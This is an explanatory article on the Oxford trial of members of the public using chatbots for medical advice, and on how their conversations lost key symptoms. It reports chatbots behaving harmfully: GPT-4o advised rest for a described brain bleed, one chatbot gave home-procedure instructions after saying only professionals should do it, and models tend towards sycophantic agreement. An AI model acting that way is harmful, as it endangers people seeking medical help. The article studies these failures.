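# How conversations between laypeople and chatbots broke down in the Oxford medical advice study

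## The trial and how its conversations were examined

The Oxford medical advice study was a randomized trial of whether chatbots help members of the public work out what illness they may have and where to seek care. The chatbots were large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) used through a chat window. When the researchers gave three chatbots the full text of ten invented medical cases, 94.9% of the answers named at least one illness that doctors considered plausible. When members of the public read the same cases and discussed them with the same chatbots, fewer than 34.5% of the participants' answers did. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports both figures. The gap of about 60 percentage points seems odd, since the participants had all the facts of the case in front of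 them and the chatbots could evidently name plausible illnesses from those facts.

One in six American adults consults a chatbot about their health at least once a month, according to survey findings cited by Bean and colleagues. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI in primary care* that policymakers increasingly describe AI as a "front door" to healthcare, the first thing a patient would meet before any doctor. Some of the confidence behind such plans comes from language models scoring highly enough to pass the US Medical Licensing Exam. Earlier studies cited by Bean and colleagues suggested that a good score might not carry over to a person using the model. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and Brodeur and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model gave physicians only a marginal advantage on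 diagnostic problems. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help. The Oxford team examined the same question with members of the general public.

### Participants, chatbots and the control group

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults living in the United Kingdom and collected their answers between 21 August and 14 October 2024. They found the participants through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting paid research volunteers, and paid each one £2.25. Each participant played a patient described in writing and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, balanced so that each resembled the UK's adult population. They gave three groups a chatbot and told the fourth, the control group, to use whatever they would normally use at home.

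The researchers chose three chatbots to represent different ways the public might encounter the technology. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4o because its large user base made it the model an ordinary person was most likely to use. They picked Meta's Llama 3 because anyone can download and adapt its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so companies building specialized medical products were likely to start from it. Cohere's Command R+ searches the open internet before it replies, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation, and the researchers included it because searching might make its answers more reliable. Participants did not know which of the three they had, and nothing in the chat window showed it. They had to use the chatbot at least once per case and could continue for as long as they liked.

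The trial's percentages describe only these three models, which date from 2024 and are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions) but were unsure whether people using them would also do better.

In a survey afterwards, most of the control group reported that they had used a search engine or gone directly to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Comments from those who had searched indicate that they also often ended up on the NHS site. Search engines made only limited use of AI summaries at the time. A few people in the control group relied on a language model and a few in the chatbot groups relied on web search, but the researchers kept everyone in their randomly assigned groups. The trial therefore measures the effect of telling people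 to use a chatbot, compared with roughly what a British adult with an internet connection would have done anyway.

The researchers collected responses until each group had supplied 600, with no more than two from any participant. Of the 2,400 responses, 1,800 came with a chatbot conversation. The original plan was for exactly 300 participants per group, each giving two responses. But a technical fault kept some chatbots from replying in time, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups. They also replaced 13 participants who had been in more than one group. As a result, the groups differ somewhat in size.

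The researchers excluded data from a further 493 people who began the study but did not finish it. Dropout can bias a randomized comparison if, for example, frustrated chatbot users leave and satisfied ones stay. But 392 of the 493 left during the opening survey, before they had seen a chatbot or a case. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the groups, with 20 to 30 in each, and the researchers found no link between dropping out and group assignment.

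### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, starting from clinical summaries by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues treatment guidance in England. They chose common conditions whose symptoms a layperson can describe without technical terms. The ten conditions range from a cold, hay fever (allergic rhinitis) and ringing in the ears (tinnitus) through anemia, gallstones, kidney stone pain (renal colic), ulcerative colitis and pneumonia to two emergencies: a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) and a bleed on the surface of the brain (subarachnoid hemorrhage). Because the scenarios were new, they could not have been in the chatbots' training data.

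Every scenario first gives the symptoms and a short history, then the patient's way of life, and finally long-term illnesses, smoking, drinking and diet. The doctors deliberately included more information than anyone needs to solve the case. In the brain bleed scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who develops a terrible headache on a night out with friends. It hurts him to look down, which is medically relevant. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* lists some of the irrelevant details: he drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams.

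The researchers had written down exactly what each participant knew, so they could trace where information was lost. If a symptom never reached the chatbot, the participant had read about it but not passed it on. In a surgery, the doctor often draws out the relevant facts by asking questions, a skill called history-taking. Participants in the trial had to decide for themselves which facts to mention unless the chatbot asked.

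Nobody in the study was ill, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. A frightened patient might describe a headache less clearly than someone reading about it at a desk, or more carefully. A real patient can also notice things that no scenario mentions.

Participants answered two questions about each scenario, and both stayed on view throughout. One was "What healthcare service do you need?" The answer to it is the disposition, the choice of what to do next, on a scale of five steps:

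- self-care, for problems the patient can manage without expert help;
- a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP);
- urgent primary care, for a patient who must see a professional soon but does not need a hospital;
- accident and emergency (A&E), for a patient who needs hospital treatment;
- an ambulance, for a patient who needs treatment on the way there.

The three doctors who wrote the scenarios also chose the correct disposition for each. They revised the texts until all three agreed that the best choice would be unambiguous to a trained professional. A participant's answer was correct only if it matched theirs, so choosing A&E when the doctors had chosen an ambulance counted as an error.

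The other question was open-ended and asked participants to explain their choice and name all the specific medical conditions they thought relevant to it. To score the replies, the researchers had four more doctors read the finished scenarios without knowing the intended answers. Each doctor listed the illnesses that could plausibly explain the symptoms, and an illness on any of the four lists counted as a relevant condition for that scenario. The doctors also marked the serious ones as red-flag conditions. In all ten scenarios, their lists included the illness the case was written around, which is some evidence that the texts were clear. The seven doctors, five GPs and two intensive care specialists, had an average of 24 years of practice.

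Participants needed to name only one relevant condition to be marked correct, and wrong guesses were not penalized. For the student's headache, the merged list included meningitis and cluster headache as well as the brain bleed, so a participant who wrote only "meningitis" had answered correctly. The rule was less generous in practice than it sounds, because participants who had used a chatbot named only 1.33 conditions on average, and most of them were in effect making a single guess.

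The matching software accepted misspellings and variant wordings as long as no more than 20% of the characters differed. The researchers set that threshold using 200 answers they had scored by hand, of which the software wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. That error rate is too low to explain a gap of 60 points.

### What the trial found

To test what the chatbots could do alone, the researchers gave each model the full scenario text and the same questions the participants had answered, collecting 60 answers per scenario, or 600 per chatbot. They asked for the disposition and the conditions separately because, in early trials, the models had been less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when asked both questions together. The researchers had preregistered the human experiment, meaning that they publicly filed its design and planned analysis in advance, but they added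 the chatbot-alone tests afterwards to make sense of its results.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Responses | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Chatbot alone: at least one relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Chatbot alone: correct disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant response (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

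On their own, the three chatbots identified relevant conditions in an average of 94.9% of cases and the correct disposition in 56.3%. Participants using them identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the correct disposition in less than 44.2%. All three groups did significantly worse at identifying conditions than the chatbot they used did alone.

The 94.9% figure comes from a chatbot that was given the whole scenario in a doctor's orderly prose, which no patient would supply. The scoring rule also favors long lists, and a chatbot asked to name all relevant conditions can easily list more than a participant who stops after one or two. Answer length may therefore explain part of the gap between the chatbot's score and the participants' scores. This problem affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group much less, because people wrote the answers in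 both groups and had the same instructions.

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users taken together (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that the control group succeeded 1.76 times as often. If the chatbot users succeeded 34.5% of the time, the most that the published figures allow, their odds were 0.345 divided by 0.655, or about 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of 48%. The control group therefore succeeded at most about 48% of the time, so people with a search engine also failed more often than they succeeded. They were also better than chatbot users at spotting danger. Bean and colleagues report that they were 1.57 times more likely to name a red-flag condition (95% confidence interval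 1.28 to 1.92). Both intervals are well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

These calculations treat the 600 responses in a group as independent, but most participants supplied two, so the intervals are a little too narrow. Even if participants' second responses had added no information, the interval for relevant conditions would still begin at about 1.3.

The article's abstract states this result more weakly, describing the chatbot users' scores on conditions and disposition as "both no better than the control group". Bean and colleagues repeat the phrase on their research group's website. It is accurate for disposition but understates the result for conditions, where the chatbot users did significantly worse. Payne and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the trial, correctly write that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify relevant conditions.

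The four groups chose the correct disposition at similar rates, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. About 43% of all answers were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. With 600 responses per group, a difference of about six percentage points would have been statistically significant, so a small benefit or harm is still possible. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

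The gap between the chatbots alone and the participants who used them was also larger for conditions than for dispositions. The chatbots alone chose the right disposition only a little more than half the time, and Llama 3's 48.8% was not significantly better than the result of the participants who used it. A participant who followed such advice would often have gone to the wrong place. But the chatbots alone almost always named a correct condition, while most participants ended up without one. The conversations can therefore show how correct information was lost mainly in the case of conditions.

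### Two ways of searching the conversations

The researchers went back to the conversations, once by machine and once by reading them, because a final score cannot show how a conversation went wrong. The participant may have left out a decisive symptom, the chatbot may have answered badly despite a good description, or the chatbot may have named the right illness and the participant written down something else. These failures all end in the same wrong answer but call for different remedies.

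The researchers used GPT-4o to search the chatbots' replies in all the chatbot conversations, with a fixed instruction to return the name of every medical condition mentioned, or only the main one where a minor condition accompanied it. They did the same with the participants' final answers. They then compared the results with the doctors' lists to check whether a relevant condition had come up in the conversation and whether one appeared in the final answer. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. This was well below their rate when tested alone but well above the rate in participants' answers, so information was lost both in what participants told the chatbots and in what they took from the replies.

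This method has good coverage, but it records only the names of illnesses. An illness that the chatbot presented as the most likely explanation counts the same as one in the middle of a long list. Under the wording of the instruction, an illness that the chatbot mentioned only to rule it out would also count. A list of names also cannot show why a relevant condition was not mentioned.

For that the researchers read transcripts. They drew 30 at random, one for each combination of the three chatbots and ten scenarios, and recorded four things about each:

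1. whether the participant's first message held enough information to identify the condition;
2. whether the participant had supplied enough by the end of the conversation;
3. whether the chatbot's suggestions were accurate;
4. whether the participant finally followed the chatbot's recommendation.

These points follow medical information through the conversation in order. If the opening message had too little information but the whole conversation had enough, the participant had added the missing details later, either in answer to a question from the chatbot or unprompted. If the information was all there and the suggestions were still wrong, the chatbot was at fault. Accurate suggestions that the participant did not follow suggest a failure at the last step. The researchers also noted anything unusual in how the participant and the chatbot interacted.

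The researchers examined 30 of the 1,800 transcripts, or one in sixty. The sample covers every scenario and every chatbot, but it has only one conversation for each combination, and another draw might have looked rather different. For a feature found in half of 30 transcripts, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way. The finding that 16 of the 30 first messages were incomplete is therefore good evidence that the problem was common, but gives only a rough idea of how common. The judgments also involve some hindsight, since it is easier to tell whether a message held "enough" information when you know the diagnosis.

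Bean and colleagues printed four conversations alongside the article: one about gallstones with Command R+, one about a kidney stone with Llama 3, and two about the brain bleed with GPT-4o. These illustrate particular failures and, in the kidney stone case, a recovery, so they are not a fair sample. At most one of the brain bleed conversations can belong to the 30, which included only one conversation for each chatbot and scenario. The researchers also released the trial's full dataset, so anyone can look for the same patterns in the other conversations. They also tested whether exam questions or simulated patients (language models instructed to play the patient) would have predicted the participants' difficulties, but neither did.

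## The gallstones conversation and the symptoms users left out

In one of the four conversations that Bean and colleagues printed, the participant played a patient with gallstones and used Command R+. VentureBeat quotes the participant as writing "I get severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" and "It can make me vomit and seems to coincide with a takeaway." Command R+ suggested indigestion. The Australian news agency AAP reported that the suggestion was indigestion or reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet. The participant then wrongly answered "indigestion".

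### What the message contained and what it lacked

Gallstones are small stones that form in the gallbladder, an organ in the upper belly that helps to digest food. Most people who have them never notice. The pain starts when a stone blocks a bile duct, one of the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the liver and other organs. According to the NHS's *Gallstones* page, the pain may feel severe, last from 30 minutes to several hours and cause vomiting. Patients feel it in the middle of the belly or just under the ribs on the right. According to the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, symptoms may be worse after a heavy meal. Ireland's health service, the HSE, says the pain can come and go and usually lasts one to five hours.

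By that standard the participant had reported a good deal. In their caption to the conversation, Bean and colleagues list three missing details that might have pointed to gallstones: the location of the pain, its severity and its frequency. Read literally, the caption is wrong about severity, because the third word of the message is "severe". The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, makes the same mistake, quoting the words "severe stomach pains" and then listing severity among the missing details in the next sentence. The researchers may have meant that the participant didn't say how bad the pain was, for example whether it made standing up impossible. But the NHS page also uses the word "severe", and few patients would think to say more unless someone asked, so the real omissions are location and frequency.

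Other participants who seem to have played the same patient left out different things. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve more conversations from two of the trial's scenarios, which it does not name, and prints three of them in whole or in part. One concerns an exhausted, breathless new mother, whose symptoms fit anemia. The other two concern stomach pain, so they must share a scenario, and their details match the gallstones message so closely that it is almost certainly the gallstones scenario.

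| | Typical of gallstones | The gallstones message | "Curled up in pain" conversation | "Pain in my tummy" conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | can be severe | "severe" | "curled up in pain" | "a bad pain" |
| Length of an attack | 30 minutes to several hours | up to an hour | not in the printed excerpt | up to an hour |
| Vomiting | possible | yes | twice in the past week | not mentioned |
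| Link with food | may be worse after a heavy meal | after a takeaway | not in the printed excerpt | after a big meal |
| Location | middle of the belly or under the right ribs | "stomach" | "abdomen" | "tummy" |
| History | attacks that come and go | not given | a few months, no improvement | not given |

In the printed text, none of the three participants said where in the belly the pain was. In everyday English, "stomach" can mean anywhere between the ribs and the hips, so a doctor who heard only that word would still have to consider the bowel, the appendix and the kidneys. Pain under the right ribs would point to the gallbladder and liver. Pain in the upper middle of the belly would be less informative, since indigestion and stomach ulcers hurt there too, but it would still rule out many other explanations.

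Frequency also helps a doctor identify the cause. One bad evening after a takeaway suggests too much rich food or food poisoning, while the same pain many times over several months, with relief in between, suggests a stone that occasionally blocks a duct and then shifts. "I get" implies more than one attack, but a doctor could not tell from the message whether there had been two or twenty.

In the "curled up in pain" conversation, a fuller history made the chatbot's advice more urgent. The chatbot first told the participant that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived". The participant replied that the trouble had gone on for a few months and that they had thrown up twice in the past week. The chatbot then called the vomiting a cause for concern, advised a visit to a healthcare provider and mentioned infections, acid reflux and stomach ulcers. The printed text does not mention gallstones.

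A doctor would also have asked about risk factors and warning signs that none of these participants mentioned. According to the NHS page, the risk is higher for women, people over 40, people living with obesity and people who have lost weight quickly. The page also lists signs that call for an ambulance or A&E, including a high temperature, yellowing skin, and pain that spreads to the back in someone who is being sick. A patient whose skin looks normal has no reason to mention it, but the doctor needs to know that before deciding the problem can wait for an appointment.

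The gaps in the message only partly excuse the chatbot. Severe pain for up to an hour, with vomiting, after what was probably a fatty meal fits a gallstone attack fairly well, and a doctor given only that description could reasonably have listed gallstones alongside indigestion. The NHS page advises anyone whose belly pain lasts longer than 30 minutes to ask for an urgent GP appointment or contact the 111 advice service, whatever the cause. The participant had given enough detail for the chatbot to offer that advice, and one question about where it hurt might have drawn out the missing details.

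### How often first messages were incomplete

Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, 16 (53%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 70%) opened with a message that gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted, though Bean and colleagues do not report how many of each. In the other nine (30% of the sample, interval 17% to 48%), the participant added no symptoms. More than nine conversations may have stayed incomplete, since participants who added symptoms may still have left out others.

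One participant's first message was just "I have a pain in my tummy". The chatbot asked whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or had been feeling stressed, and the participant added that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The chatbot attributed this to eating too much or too quickly and recommended smaller meals and a walk. It mentioned a GP only when the participant asked about one. Amelung and colleagues rated the chatbot's opening question as good practice but noted that it did not follow the question through. The question suggested only food and stress as causes, which gave the participant no reason to mention where the pain was. Amelung and colleagues deliberately picked long conversations, so most participants probably had shorter exchanges than this one.

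Chatbots sometimes named a relevant condition even when the user's first message was incomplete. If they had always failed in those cases, they could have named one in only about 47% of conversations, or 64% at the upper end of the margin of error. In the full set of conversations, each of the three chatbots named one at least 65.7% of the time. Some must therefore have identified a plausible illness from the partial description or from details that came later. The doctors' lists of relevant conditions were broad enough to make this possible.

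The researchers drew 30 conversations at random, including both successes and failures, and 16 began with an incomplete message. The New York Times article turned that count into a claim that about half the time, mistakes "appeared to be the result of user error". To measure what share of the mistakes users caused, the researchers would have had to take only the conversations that went wrong and decide whether the participant or the chatbot was responsible for each, and they published no such count.

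The phrase "user error" also implies that participants should have known what to report. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, disagrees. He argues in the same article that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

### Why people leave symptoms out

Bean and colleagues point out that patients may not know which symptoms are important. Someone who has never heard of a bile duct has no reason to think that the exact position of a pain is worth mentioning. The participant may have mentioned the takeaway meal because it seemed to explain the pain, since most people know that food can upset the stomach. That detail may have helped to steer Command R+ towards indigestion.

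A transcript doesn't show what people considered typing but left out. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) got closer to this in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* by asking 15 people to think aloud while they used a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each person imagined being the patient in two of six written cases, which covered common problems such as migraine, insomnia and digestive trouble. Faced with an empty text box, eight were unsure how to begin or what to disclose. One wondered whether to start with a few symptoms or "give my entire medical history". Both a frequent chatbot user and people who had never tried one were unsure where to start. Eleven had trouble describing bodily sensations in words that the chatbot would interpret as they intended.

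Some of the omissions were deliberate. Five people tested whether they could trust the chatbot before telling it much, opening with questions such as "what are migraines?" and comparing the reply with what they already knew. If the reply disappointed them, they disclosed nothing further. Another four avoided personal details and asked only general questions, even though the patient was fictional. One participant in the Oxford study also appeared to have withheld information on purpose and later used it to check the conditions that the chatbot suggested.

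Others intended to describe all their symptoms, but gradually. Five people in the think-aloud study spread their symptoms over several messages, starting with those they could describe clearly. Six began with whatever they considered most serious, and one of them planned to "wait and see what questions it asks me". Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to give out information slowly rather than all at once. This works with a doctor, who will ask for the rest, but a chatbot that offers a diagnosis after the first message can end the conversation before the patient has mentioned the other symptoms.

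Four people, all over 65, had a better method. They used the questions they remembered doctors asking at past appointments (when a symptom began, how often it came, how bad it was) as a checklist. In the gallstones conversation, answering the question about how often the symptom came would have supplied one of the two missing facts. Ramesh and colleagues had 15 participants, so they can show that these habits exist but not how common they are among the public.

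The form of a question can also keep facts out of a conversation. Several participants in the Oxford trial mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and Bean and colleagues observe that this limited what the chatbot could reply. Someone who asks whether stress is causing a headache, rather than what might be causing it, has already picked one explanation, and the natural reply is about stress. That reply may be accurate, since stress can cause many symptoms, but still not help identify the illness. The participant also has little reason to list other symptoms, because a question about stress seems complete without them.

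### Whether real patients do the same

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied real users' conversations, whereas the Oxford participants and the people who thought aloud were playing a part. They searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for ones in which users wanted health information. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, has about 11,000 conversations and 25,000 user messages. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did most of the sorting and labelling, using categories the researchers drew up with two clinicians.

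Users left out context here as well. Some asked for a diagnosis or a treatment and only later disclosed relevant medical history. One asked how to lower a laboratory value, then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of such cases but no rate, so their frequency can't be compared with the Oxford figure of 53%. They do report that 55% of the conversations consisted of a single user message and the reply, so in those the user never added a forgotten symptom.

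The average message from a real user was 24 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The gallstones message, at 22 words, was about that length. The comparison is loose because many of the real messages were general questions with no symptoms to describe, but it doesn't suggest that the participant was unusually brief.

Paruchuri and colleagues measured how often users asked leading questions in messages seeking a treatment recommendation. They counted a question as leading if, for instance, the user asked whether a particular drug would work for a condition instead of asking which drug would be best. About 23% of these messages contained a leading question, as did about 33% of the conversations in which a user sought a treatment recommendation at least once. A person checked 100 of the labels and found 88% correct.

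Leading questions are dangerous because language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions to see how many proposed an inappropriate treatment. One counted 26 and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18, or 24% of the 75. In one case, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions anyway.

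These questions were about treatments, whereas the Oxford participants were trying to identify an illness. In both cases, users suggested an answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it, so role-play does not seem to explain the closed questions in the trial. HealthChat-11K is also an imperfect sample of ordinary use. It contains only English conversations, some several years old, and people who know their messages will enter a public dataset may be more guarded than in private.

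Ethan Goh, who leads the AI Research and Science Evaluation Network at Stanford University, objected in the New York Times article that people may discuss a made-up case with a chatbot differently from their own health. Participants could therefore have left out more details than real patients would. They were summarizing a page of text for a small fee and lost nothing by stopping early. Someone who has had the same pain for months knows where it hurts without looking it up, and has a strong reason to keep asking until the answer makes sense.

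There are equally good reasons to expect real patients to leave out more. The participants had every fact written out in plain words, while a real patient has to notice a symptom, remember it and find a way to describe it. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain would not write good prompts. She added that patients sometimes lie to clinicians out of embarrassment, which someone playing a fictional patient has less reason to do. HealthChat-11K shows that real users leave things out, but nobody has measured whether they do so more often than the Oxford participants did.

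The objection is weaker against the comparison with the control group, whose members read the same scenarios and had no more at stake, yet named relevant conditions more often. One possible reason is that search results can remind people of symptoms they left out of their query. Someone who searches for stomach pain after meals and lands on the NHS gallstones page will find pain under the right ribs described there, and can check it against the scenario. A chatbot that has just suggested indigestion doesn't give the user that reminder. The researchers did not test this explanation.

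Bean and colleagues chose written cases mainly to limit the risk to participants. Bad advice could have killed a person with a real brain bleed, and in one conversation GPT-4o did recommend rest to someone describing that condition. Written cases also gave every group the same problems to solve, and let the researchers study how people and chatbots exchanged information without the added effect of fear. After three small pilot studies, they rewrote the scenarios to address each participant as "you", which brought the cases closer to the reader than the original third-person versions. They recommend more realistic tests only once chatbots succeed with written cases.

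## Two descriptions of a brain bleed and two opposite answers

Two participants playing the student with the brain bleed both told GPT-4o that they had a bad headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in the light. It told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of a chatbot answering similar messages inconsistently. But the messages differed in some ways, and one of those differences would have mattered to any doctor.

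### Why a sudden headache is a warning sign

A subarachnoid hemorrhage is a rare stroke in which blood escapes into the space between the brain and the inside of the skull. According to the NHS's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page, the usual cause is a burst aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel. Surgeons stop the bleeding by clipping the vessel shut or threading metal coils into the bulge to block it.

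The pain is sudden because the blood arrives suddenly. It rises from nothing to its worst in a few minutes, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *Thunderclap headache pathway*, a guide for clinicians. Doctors call this a thunderclap headache. NICE's *Recommendations* on the condition give a typical time to peak of one to five minutes and class the headache as a red-flag symptom. (NICE is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.)

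Most thunderclap headaches have a cause other than a subarachnoid hemorrhage, such as migraine. NICE's *Rationale and impact* estimates that around 10% of these patients have a hemorrhage. NICE still tells clinicians to send anyone with a suspected bleed to an emergency department immediately, because waiting is dangerous. Around half of the people who survive a burst aneurysm bleed again from the same place within weeks, and more than half of those second bleeds can be fatal. The risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours, and a brain scan is most accurate in the first six hours.

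A doctor therefore needs to know how quickly the headache began. When a patient has an unexplained, acute and severe headache, NICE tells clinicians to find out how quickly it started and how long the pain took to reach its worst. The NHS tells the public to call 999 for a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away.

### The two messages compared

Both participants had read in the scenario's first sentence that the patient "is suddenly experiencing a really severe headache", but only one told the chatbot that the headache began suddenly. The table compares the two conversations as they appear in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted.

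| | "Terrible headache" conversation | "Worst headache ever" conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | not mentioned | "suddenly", twice |
| Severity | "terrible" | "the worst headache ever" |
| Neck | stiff, "so I can't look down" | stiff |
| Light | "hurts my eyes" | "cannot stand the light" |
| Concentration | not mentioned | "can't concentrate" |
| Question to the chatbot | none | "What action should I take?" |
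| Causes GPT-4o suggested | migraine or tension headache | meningitis or a brain hemorrhage |
| GPT-4o's advice | rest in a dark, quiet room, drink fluids, consider over-the-counter pain relief, see a professional if symptoms persist or worsen | go to the emergency room or call emergency services |

The word "suddenly" describes how quickly the headache began, which NICE tells doctors to ask about. "The worst headache ever" is also informative, because it comes close to the description on NHS 111 Wales' *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page, which says the typical headache is unlike anything the patient has experienced before. "Terrible" doesn't convey this, since someone with regular migraines might describe their usual headaches that way.

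Trouble concentrating is harder to interpret. NICE lists new signs of altered brain function among the symptoms of a bleed, but its examples are serious, such as seizures and reduced consciousness, and any bad headache can make it hard to concentrate. The direct question about what action to take may have mattered because it asked for a decision about care. A user who only describes a headache might want a diagnosis, relief or sympathy, and GPT-4o offered all three, beginning with "I'm sorry to hear that."

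The "terrible headache" message was more informative on one point. The participant reported being unable to look down. NICE's list of signs includes limited or painful bending of the neck, which a doctor would check for in an examination, so the participant had in effect volunteered the result of that check. GPT-4o still suggested a migraine or a tension headache.

GPT-4o told this participant to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. A subarachnoid hemorrhage causes a persistent headache, so a patient who followed this advice might eventually have sought help. But GPT-4o gave no time limit, and a night's rest would have lasted past the six hours in which a scan is most accurate and taken up much of the 24 hours in which a second bleed is most likely.

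Even the better answer was imperfect. GPT-4o suggested either the emergency room or the emergency services, which are separate steps on the trial's scale, so a participant who trusted the chatbot completely still had to choose between them.

### Why one pair cannot identify the cause

Accounts of the trial differ on which words changed the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues single out "suddenly" on their research group's website. The Express Tribune (2026) omits that word and contrasts only "terrible" with "worst headache ever", which makes GPT-4o's behavior look more arbitrary than it was. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". Adam Mahdi was more cautious, telling Science News that nobody knows why the change in description had such an effect.

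Mahdi's caution is justified. The messages differ in at least four ways that might have influenced the answer: the sudden onset, the superlative, the trouble concentrating and the direct question. Any one of these could have been enough, or it might have taken two together. GPT-4o gave "sudden, severe headache with neck stiffness and light sensitivity" as its reason for concern and didn't mention concentration. That is a clue, but a chatbot summarizing a message will naturally repeat its words, whether or not they determined the advice.

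The difference may also have been partly luck. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, choosing likelier words more often, so the same message can receive different answers. If GPT-4o had sent half of all users with these symptoms to hospital regardless of their wording, two users would have received conflicting advice half the time. Even at 90%, they would have received conflicting advice 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1, doubled because either user could be the one not sent).

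The way the researchers found the pair makes luck harder to rule out. The trial had 600 GPT-4o conversations, randomly distributed over ten scenarios, so about 60 concerned the brain bleed. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o recommended rest in 5% of these, whatever the participants wrote. Three conversations would then contain bad advice and 57 would not, which gives 171 (3 × 57) possible pairs with conflicting advice. Some of those pairs would probably have similar wording, so anyone who reads through the conversations and picks out the most striking contrast can find one even if wording has no effect.

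A proper test would separate the effect of wording from luck by sending each message many times and changing one phrase at a time. Starting from the "terrible headache" message, an experimenter would add only "It came on suddenly", then only the superlative, then only the trouble concentrating, then only the question, and count how often each version led to emergency advice. The experimenter could also remove these phrases one at a time from the other message. If sudden onset was decisive, the share of emergency answers should rise sharply when it is added and fall when it is removed. With 100 runs of each version, a difference of about 14 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

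To find out whether the four phrases work only together, the experimenter would need to test all 16 possible combinations, which at 100 runs each makes 1,600 runs. A computer could do this easily, but the test would have to use the same version of GPT-4o, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company has phased out the model used in the trial.

Bean and colleagues sent each full scenario to each chatbot 60 times, but their article does not report resending the participants' own messages. An easier but weaker check would be to sort the roughly 60 GPT-4o conversations about the brain bleed in the published dataset by whether the participant mentioned sudden onset, then compare the advice. Participants who mentioned it may also have given fuller descriptions, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of that detail, but it would be far more informative than comparing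 two conversations.

### Inconsistency or omission

The two messages have similar wording, but only one mentions the sudden onset, the most important fact in the case. Bean and colleagues note this difference in their caption to the transcripts, yet they describe the messages as "very similar" and discuss them under the heading of inconsistent responses. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, likewise refers to "slight variations in the questions asked".

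On that reading, the "terrible headache" conversation resembles the gallstones one. The participant had read a decisive detail and left it out, as happened in more than half of the first messages the researchers sampled. A doctor, too, would respond differently to the two descriptions, and a chatbot that ignored "suddenly" would be more dangerous than one that reacted to it. The research group's website lists "suddenly" alongside "Saudi Arabia" as an example of wording that changed the answers, but the comparison is misleading because the sudden onset was central to its scenario and the trip to Saudi Arabia was not.

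The participant's omission does not fully excuse GPT-4o, though. The participant had no way of knowing that the speed of onset mattered so much, but a clinician following NICE guidance would have asked about it. GPT-4o could also have asked, or told the participant to call 999 if the headache had come on suddenly. Instead, it suggested two common and mostly harmless explanations.

The size of the change is also hard to defend. A cautious adviser who heard about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light might have recommended same-day care, then an ambulance after learning that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o's advice went from self-care to emergency care, opposite ends of the trial's scale. Both readings are therefore partly right, because the participant left out a vital fact and GPT-4o treated its absence as reassuring.

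Bean and colleagues also argue that this sensitivity makes chatbots harder to learn to use. People learn to use a tool by forming an idea of how it will behave, which is difficult when small changes in wording produce large changes in advice. A participant told to rest would have had no reason to suspect that one more word might have changed the recommendation. The researchers expect that chatbots will have to become more consistent before the public can rely on them for medical advice.

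### Whether the advice to rest was wrong on the facts given

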